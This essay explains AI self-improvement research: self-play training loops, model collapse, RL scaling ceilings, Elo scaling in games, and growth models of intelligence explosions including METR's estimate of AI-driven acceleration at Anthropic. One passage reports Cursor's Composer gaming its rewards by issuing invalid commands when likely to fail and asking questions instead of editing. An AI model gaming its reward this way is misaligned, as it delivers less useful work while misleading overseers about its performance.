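R-Zero, a method from 2025, has no verifier. It starts with two copies of a language model, a questioner and a solver, and needs no human questions or answers. Each round goes as follows:

1. The questioner writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one several times.
2. Training rewards the questioner most when half of the solver's answers agree, a sign that the question is neither too easy nor too hard.
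3. The questioner writes thousands of new questions, and a filter keeps those on which roughly 30% to 80% of the answers agree.
4. The solver trains on these questions, with its own most common answer counting as correct.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for ten rounds on a model with four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They compared the loop with R-Quest, their modified version of it. The table gives average scores on seven maths tests.

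| Method | Before training | Best of first five rounds | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 46.2 | 49.1 | 34.6 |
| R-Quest | 46.2 | 51.6 | 51.9 |

R-Zero peaked in the third round and finished well below where it had started. One reason was that the share of sampled questions that made sense fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had missing conditions or contradicted themselves. The filter made this worse, since only 28% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. A question with no right answer probably produces scattered answers, and the filter can't distinguish it from a valid question of suitable difficulty.

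To test whether invalid questions had caused the damage, Li and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid questions repaired. The copy trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the other. The questions had also become repetitive, with three types making up 60% of a fifth-round sample. R-Zero's penalty for repetition did not detect this because it compared the questions' wording rather than their mathematics.

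R-Quest adds a check for each fault. Before the loop starts, the solver learns to recognize invalid questions from examples labelled by a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol. During the loop, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any of them is essentially the same task. If a share p of the questions are of the same type, a question of that type passes this check with a probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%.

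These checks prevented the collapse, but progress still slowed. The last five rounds raised R-Quest's best score by only about 0.3 points. A stronger model supplied some of R-Quest's knowledge of what makes a question valid, so R-Quest isn't a closed loop.

### Model collapse and the limits of self-judgement

The outcome can be worse when the output isn't judged. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and continued for nine generations. Errors built up and rare content disappeared, a process they called model collapse. The ninth-generation model responded to an opening about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

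A much simpler model can collapse in the same way. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is on average 1% too low, so after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. The extremes vanish first because a small sample seldom includes them.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this experiment discarded the real data, which developers have no reason to do. In their version, each generation's output was added to the original data and the output of earlier generations. For a simple linear model, they proved that the extra error from noisy data grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace old. If data accumulate, the extra error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first-generation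 level, because the contributions of successive generations shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a series that adds up to π²/6. Their experiments with language and image models also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

This is a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it doesn't explain how a model could improve. The bound only limits how much worse later models can get than the first. For them to get better, the training loop needs some information about which outputs are better than others.

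A model can supply some of that information itself if it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Yuda Song and colleagues (2024) called the resulting gain the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and when it checks them it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are right. If training makes the model produce only answers it would accept, its accuracy rises to 67%. But if it makes the same mistakes each time it checks, it will now accept everything it writes, and another round will add nothing.

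Song and colleagues found that the gap was generally larger for models with more initial training but absent on some tasks, such as recalling facts. When they repeated the loop, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds. R-Zero's peak in round three fits that finding, although R-Zero uses a majority vote to judge answers.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR in 2022. They had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer. When the model failed, they gave it the answer and had it try again to write reasoning that reached it. They then trained the original model on all the reasoning they had kept, and repeated the process until scores stopped rising. A model with six billion parameters reached 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the score of a model 30 times larger that had been trained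 directly on the answers.

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own responses to instructions, then trained it to prefer its best responses to its worst. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by another AI model, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and to 20.4% after a second. It was still rising in the second round, but two rounds would not have been enough to reveal R-Zero's decline either.

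### Proof checkers and program tests

A proof checker removes one source of error because it never accepts a wrong proof. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,323 maths problems in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. For each problem the model hasn't yet solved, one copy of it, called the Conjecturer, writes a simpler, related problem. A second copy, the Solver, attempts each original and new problem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The Solver then trains on correct proofs of the harder problems.

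The Conjecturer gets no reward for a problem that the Solver never solves or solves too easily. For any other problem, its reward is a value that increases with difficulty, multiplied by a score from the Guide, a third copy that rates how relevant and cleanly stated the problem is.

The loop ran for 200 rounds, compared with ten for R-Zero. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the small model had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could solve with four attempts at each problem. But the gains slowed, and the team estimated from a fitted curve that the model would eventually solve at most 67.1% of the problems. Without the Guide, the estimated limit was 65.5%. That difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1% by which the estimate varied when the team refitted the curve to random halves of the data.

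Problems related to the unsolved ones seem to have mattered more than the Guide. When the Conjecturer wrote problems without access to the unsolved ones or the Guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its rewarded attempts. The Solver had plenty of new problems it could solve, but they didn't help it solve the original ones. A frozen Conjecturer helped at first, but the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it could write.

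The proofs in these experiments were always correct, so bad verification can't explain the slowdown. But the proof checker couldn't test whether a problem was worth proving. Without the Guide, more than 80% of the new problems eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that", which were nearly ten times as long as normal.

Chen and Li (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that a self-play system can increase its number of proved theorems exponentially if the network of related theorems is well connected. But most of these theorems may be contrived, a problem they also discuss, so the number of proofs is a poor measure of ability.

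Programs offer a similar check. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes small programming puzzles, the computer runs the code to get the true answers, and the same model tries to solve the puzzles. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) instead uses a formal verifier, which checks whether a program meets its specification.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real software. A model inserts a bug into a working program, weakens the tests so they no longer catch it, and then tries to repair the program. A repair succeeds if the program passes the original tests. If the model repairs a bug in a share s of its attempts, the reward for inserting that bug is 1 − 1.8s, so a bug it fixes 10% of the time earns 0.82 and one it fixes half the time earns 0.1. Bugs that it always or never fixes earn a penalty. Failed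 repairs become new bugs for later attempts.

The model's scores on two standard tests of software repair rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points, and throughout training it outperformed a model that learned from bug reports and tests written or selected by people. Training only on bugs from earlier rounds worked less well than continuing to invent new ones, much as the frozen Conjecturer eventually held back the Solver. Even good tests did not guarantee useful practice, because simple instructions for inserting bugs led to trivial one-line changes.

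### Self-play from random numbers

The language models above had learned from human text before they began to train themselves. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead started from random parameters in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. A generator writes short programs, the computer runs them, and a learner tries to predict each program's output. The generator gets a larger reward when its program moves the learner further in the direction the learner has recently been learning. This reward discourages programs whose output is either a pattern the learner has already mastered or random noise it could never predict.

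Although the learner never trained on real text, images or sound, its predictions of them steadily improved. Its prediction error on web text fell as a power law in computing, with a floor and an exponent of 0.123, so each tenfold increase in computing removed about 25% of the error above the floor. That exponent is larger than the 0.048 to 0.099 published for models trained on real text, but the floor is also higher because self-play can teach general patterns such as repetition and nesting but not facts about the world.

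The generator's programs also became better training data. New learners predicted real data better when trained on programs from its later versions than on programs from its earlier ones. The generator produced the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random programs would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. This improvement is closer to Good's idea than anything in the aircraft or car plants, whose records show no sign that they got better at finding improvements. But the exponent of 0.123 already includes the benefit of better training data, and the gains still shrank. The models were also tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones would behave the same way.

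### Agents that learn on the job

Learning by doing happens while a factory is making goods to sell. Most AI systems do not learn this way. According to *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, systems trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning once people start using them.

One alternative is to leave the model unchanged and give it a memory. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated requests to a bank's customer service, with four attempts at each. After an attempt, the model received a success or failure signal, wrote a short rule about what to do or avoid, and stored it for later. This raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the same model without a memory. When the model also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. It then solved 22 of the 84 tasks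 it had never solved without a memory.

Some of this gain must come from remembering solutions to repeated tasks, which is useful in a bank but is little evidence of improvement on new problems. Tablan and his co-authors also work for the company that makes the memory system. Their most interesting result is that two different models could use each other's memories. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it used rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points when it used Mistral's rules. The car plant's second shift similarly benefited from the first shift's experience.

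The other approach is to keep retraining the model on its own work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor does this with its programming model, Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for new faults. It can release a new version every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the share of Composer's edits that people kept rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

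Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. The training data originally left out attempts with an invalid command, so the model learned to give one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to reply with questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed and changed the rewards. Without supervision, training would have continued to raise the model's score while making it less useful.

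Developers sometimes use another model to judge a system's output when neither users nor tests can. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for video-game worlds. Google's Gemini sets the agent's tasks and scores its attempts. The agent then trains on this scored experience, so its progress depends partly on how well Gemini recognizes success.

### Training curves that level off

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough measurements of where the gains from such training stop. The model generated only the solutions, since the problems were fixed and had known answers. For each update in the standard setup, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems, a program checked the answers, and training made successful attempts more likely. The longest run made 7,400 updates of this kind and used 100,000 hours of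 GPU time.

Success on 1,000 problems that the team had set aside followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after an amount of computing C, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for the team's best method, which gives these figures:

| Computing, relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain |
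|---|---|
| 1/4 | 6% |
| 1/2 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

A curve fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted the second half closely. In a comparison of training methods, the best method had an estimated ceiling of 61%, plus or minus about two points.

Short runs can hide such a ceiling. Between half and twice C_mid, each doubling of computing power adds 30% of the total gain, so the results look like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extending that line by one more doubling would predict 110% of the possible gain instead of 94%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only after far more computing power than most runs use. It found that a straight line fitted its own data about as well as the S-curve. Both fits gave reliable forecasts for maths up to twice the computing power, but not for programming or planning.

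The ceiling also depended on the training method. In one set of runs, storing some numbers more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%, because small rounding differences had been corrupting the training signal. Allowing longer answers also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the compute. Other changes, such as how the training averaged its errors, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

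### New abilities or sharper ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. If training raises the single-attempt chance to 60%, the model has become much more reliable, but the original model could already find a solution given enough attempts.

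*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence suggesting that reinforcement learning (RL) usually works mainly by making a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. Models without RL training catch up with RL-trained ones when both get many attempts. RL also makes the model's answers less varied.

One explanation is that a model can't learn from successes it never produces. If it has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, only 1.6% of batches of 16 attempts contain a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the problems that most need new methods also provide no reward. It argues that a curriculum, which presents training problems in a planned order, can overcome this limit.

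*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simpler tasks lets a model combine them into reasoning that the original model lacked. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Raising its success at each step to 90% raises the overall rate to about 35%. Each step has only become more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. The two sides may therefore disagree more about what counts as a new ability than about what training does.

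The Lean experiment provides more direct evidence that self-generated problems can extend what a model can do. Bailey and colleagues found that self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, but left the rest unsolved. Self-play also solved more problems overall than sampling many more proofs did.

### Games and the Elo scale

The most famous successes of self-play are in games. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying any human games. The program played against itself, using a neural network to suggest moves and a search through possible continuations to find better ones. The rules of Go determined the winner. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the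 program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, a more general version, soon mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well.

The progress of such programs looks different from a factory's learning curve partly because researchers measure it in Elo ratings, a scale from chess. Suppose each player has a strength γ, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). The Elo rating is then

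Elo = 400·log₁₀ γ + constant

A player with a 400-point lead is ten times as strong and wins 10 games out of 11. If strength is a power of computing, γ = k·C^a, then

Elo = 400a·log₁₀ C + constant

If playing strength follows a power law in compute, Elo plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength increases with computing in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each network improved slowly, then quickly, and then plateaued. But the best result across all the networks rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing, until it reached perfect play.

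A slope of 500 means that a is 1.25, so the results can look like increasing or diminishing returns, depending on the measure. Doubling the computing more than doubles a player's strength. In Elo, however, going from 10 to 100 units of computing adds 500 points, while the next 500 points take another 900 units.

Jones points out that a player with twice as much computing power as its opponent wins roughly two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number won. This game resembles Muth's model of a factory that tries random methods and keeps the best. A self-play program may therefore be collecting good strategies at a steady rate without getting any better at finding them, though the resemblance doesn't prove it.

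Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar power laws in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Because ratings can mislead if programs only play others of their own kind, Neumann and Gros recalculated the ratings from games involving a separate program that can solve the game. They found almost the same exponent for larger networks.

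### The curves beside those of factories

These experiments can be compared with factories in the shape of the curve, the level of the ceiling and what restarted progress. The shapes are closer than they look. Well beyond C_mid, the failure rate in the equation of Khatri and colleagues is approximately

1 − R = (1 − A) + (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^(−B)

This is the formula for a factory cost curve with a floor, but the speeds are very different. With B at 2, going from 50% to 94% of the possible gain takes four times the computing. On an 80% curve, the same proportional fall in the cost above the floor would take about 770 times the experience. Self-play from random parameters is slower than either, with an exponent of 0.123. So the AI results share a general shape with factory cost curves but have no typical learning rate, and R-Zero's collapse doesn't fit that shape.

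Ceilings are harder to compare. The car plant removed about 86% of its defects in a year. R-Quest's ten rounds reduced wrong answers from 54% to 48%, a relative fall of about 11%. But the score depends on how hard the test questions are, and researchers choose difficult ones. Most AI ceilings are also extrapolated from a fitted curve, whereas Baloff's factories had visibly stopped improving. Hex is the clearest exception, because perfect play sets an upper limit.

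Repeating the same work did not restart progress for long in either the factories or the AI experiments. Factories moved on to new designs and equipment, or an outside team showed them what to change. In the AI experiments, larger networks, longer answers, more precise arithmetic and better-chosen problems raised the limit on performance. A Conjecturer or bug-writer that kept learning could supply some of the new problems within the system, and this worked better than a fixed supply. Researchers made the other changes, although AI systems that do AI research could in principle make them too.

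## Growth models and the measured pace of AI laboratories

An AI laboratory's product can do some of the laboratory's own research. A language model can write code for training its successor, whereas a B-17 could not help Boeing plan the next bomber. Economists have adapted standard growth equations to work out whether this speeds up progress or only sustains it, and since late 2026 there have been some measurements to compare with the equations.

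### The returns parameter

Most of these growth models come down to one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, k is a constant and r is the returns parameter. Dividing both sides by A gives capability's percentage growth rate, k·A^(r−1). As capability increases, this rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. The next table assumes that the first doubling of capability takes a year.

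| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 months | 20 years | none |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | none |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | after 7.7 years |
| 1.8 | 2.5 days | 2.3 years | after 2.3 years |

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how recent work builds r from simpler parts. The starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

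dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 62% more progress. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder, as in the equation for chip density. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate falls steadily, so progress is slower than exponential.

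AI changes this by making L depend on A. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can, and let A be its computational efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing. A laboratory with an amount C of computing then has research labour of L = C·A, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research labour, which raises the pace of progress by λ%, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers the pace by β%. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β.

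Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 0.2 for chip density, with λ set to 1. Research effort rose by only about 14% per doubling of density, because chipmakers had to pay people to do the research. If effort had doubled each time density did, r would have been 1.8, as in the last row of the table. For the American economy as a whole, β was above 3, which would put r below −1 even with fully automated research. The value of r for AI therefore depends a great deal on which kind of research AI research resembles.

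Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in labour, not intelligence. More efficient software lets a laboratory run more copies of the same AI researcher, but none of them is any cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### What takes the place of demand

The equation has the same form as the loop in which lower costs raise a manufacturer's sales. Let X be all the research labour done so far. If λ is 1, Jones's equation makes A proportional to X^(1/β) once X is large. The computing needed for a given task is proportional to 1/A, so it falls as X^(−1/β). This is Wright's law, with research labour as experience and 1/β as the learning exponent b.

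The strength of the manufacturer's loop was b times the price elasticity of demand, ε. The laboratory's loop depends on the supply of AI researchers instead of demand from buyers. When the laboratory's software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so the quantity that corresponds to ε is exactly 1. Because the laboratory uses the added research capacity itself, it avoids the problem of saturated markets, at least for a while.

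With an elasticity of 1, the loop runs away only if b is above 1, which means each doubling of cumulative research must cut the computing needed for a task by more than half. An 80% curve has an exponent of 0.32, and the median for the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied was about 0.6. At either rate of learning, a laboratory's progress would gradually slow if it got no more chips. But those exponents describe production, and software research may well have steeper returns.

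Ordinary demand still matters, because customers and investors pay for the chips. If computing grows by φ% for every 1% gain in A, r rises to 1 + λ(1 + φ) − β. Computing can also grow for outside reasons, much as Nordhaus's demand did. If it grows at a steady rate g_C and r is below 1, efficiency settles at a growth rate of

λ·g_C/(1 − r)

With λ at 0.5 and r at 0.8, software would improve two and a half times as fast as the stock of computing grew, and would slow down once the laboratory could no longer buy more computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth therefore came from spending more money rather than cheaper computing, and no company can multiply its spending by 3.5 every year for long.

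### Estimates for a software explosion

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) tried to put numbers on an explosion that relies on better software alone, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They express returns as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In Jones's notation this ratio is λ/β, so it is above 1 exactly when r is. (A ratio of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, which gives r = 1.1.)

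Their central estimate of the ratio is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that returns shrink as software approaches its limits, so the explosion ends by itself. They estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These probabilities rest on judgement about several uncertain quantities. The range for the ratio alone includes both a loop that dies down quickly and one that runs away within a year or two.

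Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to several fields of research that help one another. In a simple case with two fields, the amount of AI labour depends on both software efficiency and chip quality. Growth then runs away if λ/β for software plus λ/β for chips exceeds 1. Two fields that each have a ratio of 0.6 would slow down on their own but produce runaway growth together. Low returns in each field taken separately therefore don't rule out an explosion, although growth through better chips also has to wait for new factories.

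All of this assumes that research labour is what AI research needs. Laboratories also need computing to run experiments, and a million AI researchers may achieve little if they have to share too few chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, which describes how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, the inputs can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back progress however much there is of the other.

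An example shows what is at stake. If the two inputs are equally important at the start, and the amount of research labour then rises a hundredfold while computing stays fixed, the pace of research rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research input |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

At 0.5, even infinite labour could only double the input. Effective λ would then shrink towards zero, and r would fall to 1 − β, which is below 1.

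Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers. It was about 2.6 when they counted all research computing alike, but close to zero when they measured computing by how many experiments it could support at the scale of the largest current models. The data can't show which measure is right, because that depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. If they do, clever researchers can make a lot of progress with few chips. If researchers need nearly full-sized tests, computing limits the pace, and the requirement grows with every larger model.

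### Generation time

In the equation for dA/dt, any improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. Ord shows that the length of this cycle, called the generation time, changes which kinds of growth are possible.

If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of time, say one year. If the improvement instead takes effect only at the end of each year, A rises by A² once a year, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date and has only doubled when the continuous version becomes infinite. However steeply returns increase, A stays finite as long as the generation time has a minimum above zero, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds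 a finite amount.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general result that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times of successive rounds add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound over infinitely many rounds. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite total, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by an enormous factor. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so adding a fixed amount of capability in each round is enough to produce a singularity.

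In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how growth could become infinite in a finite time. If AIs do the research and double the speed of the computers they run on in each round, each round takes half as long as the one before. If the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds would fit within four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. They range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for a better method of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), to decades for a new way of printing chips. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower loops keep producing their own. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) puts the gap between two recent OpenAI pretraining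 efforts at five to six months, and cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. At that pace, a laboratory can complete the pretraining loop only two or three times a year.

An intelligence explosion would still be fast if generation time had a minimum. If Solomonoff's rounds could shrink only to one month, they would last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and then one month each. The growth rate would then stop rising, but capability would still double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year. Ord sketches a similar course, in which growth is exponential at a human pace, becomes faster than exponential while AI shortens the generation time, settles at a much faster exponential, and finally levels off. On this account, a laboratory could have an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense without anything in the model going to infinity.

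### The pace at Anthropic

The most direct observations come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

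The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the usual method had understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

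*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and 80% of the increase was due to AI, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is a large effect, but well short of AI doing most of the research.

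Outsiders can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

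A competing explanation requires no help from AI. Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, had already produced one acceleration. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, when the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's ongoing thread, argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If so, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If AI labour had added a further speed-up to the first, one might expect the industry's frontier to have doubled its pace twice, but it has not.

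This argument seems to explain the timing of the acceleration well, and METR gives other factors more weight in late 2025. It explains less well why progress was still fast a year later, and METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not. The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. Another forum commenter, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), refitted METR's graph as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. That fit would leave a smaller part of the acceleration for AI help to explain.

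### The fall in pretraining loss

The other new measurement looks much more dramatic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The measure is perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

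In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines for METR to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss was measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

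The usual growth in computing can't produce this pattern. Loss typically falls as a power law in computing, down to some floor. When computing grows exponentially, the distance to the floor shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so the yearly fall in loss should get smaller. A steeper fall requires faster growth in computing, better training methods, or both.

The better methods may not have come from AI. gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem in early 2026, which let it apply two years of ordinary human research all at once and use computing power it previously could not use. The earlier part of the record supports this. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The factor of seven is partly due to comparing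 2026 with a period when pretraining had nearly stalled. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year over the whole record, so the recent rate is about three times the average.

Some of the change could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the test set is small, and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and the tokenization change at GPT-4o would not explain a bend almost two years later.

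Loss also doesn't measure capability as a whole. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Most progress from 2023 to 2025 was of a kind that can't be seen in loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same objection for Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time.

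Broad capability indices show no sevenfold break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested a possible reason on 5 December. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use a long answer, so a model that predicts single tokens much better may not gain as much when it can write thousands of tokens to solve a problem.

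Neither company's loss record shows how much of the improvement came from AI labour. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, so OpenAI may be counting on a larger effect from AI labour than it has seen so far.

### What a doubling of pace implies about r

It is tempting to read r directly off these figures. The percentage growth rate of A is k·A^(r−1), so if k stays the same and growth doubles while capability rises by a factor F, then

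r = 1 + log 2/log F

A tenfold rise in capability would give r = 1.3 and a thousandfold rise 1.1. Either would put the laboratory above the threshold.

The calculation fails for several reasons. The first is that a benchmark index is measured in points, and nobody knows how many points correspond to a doubling of A. If points are proportional to the logarithm of A, a straight line on the index means exponential growth, as with r = 1. If they are proportional to A, the same line means linear growth, as with r = 0. Elo ratings have the same problem.

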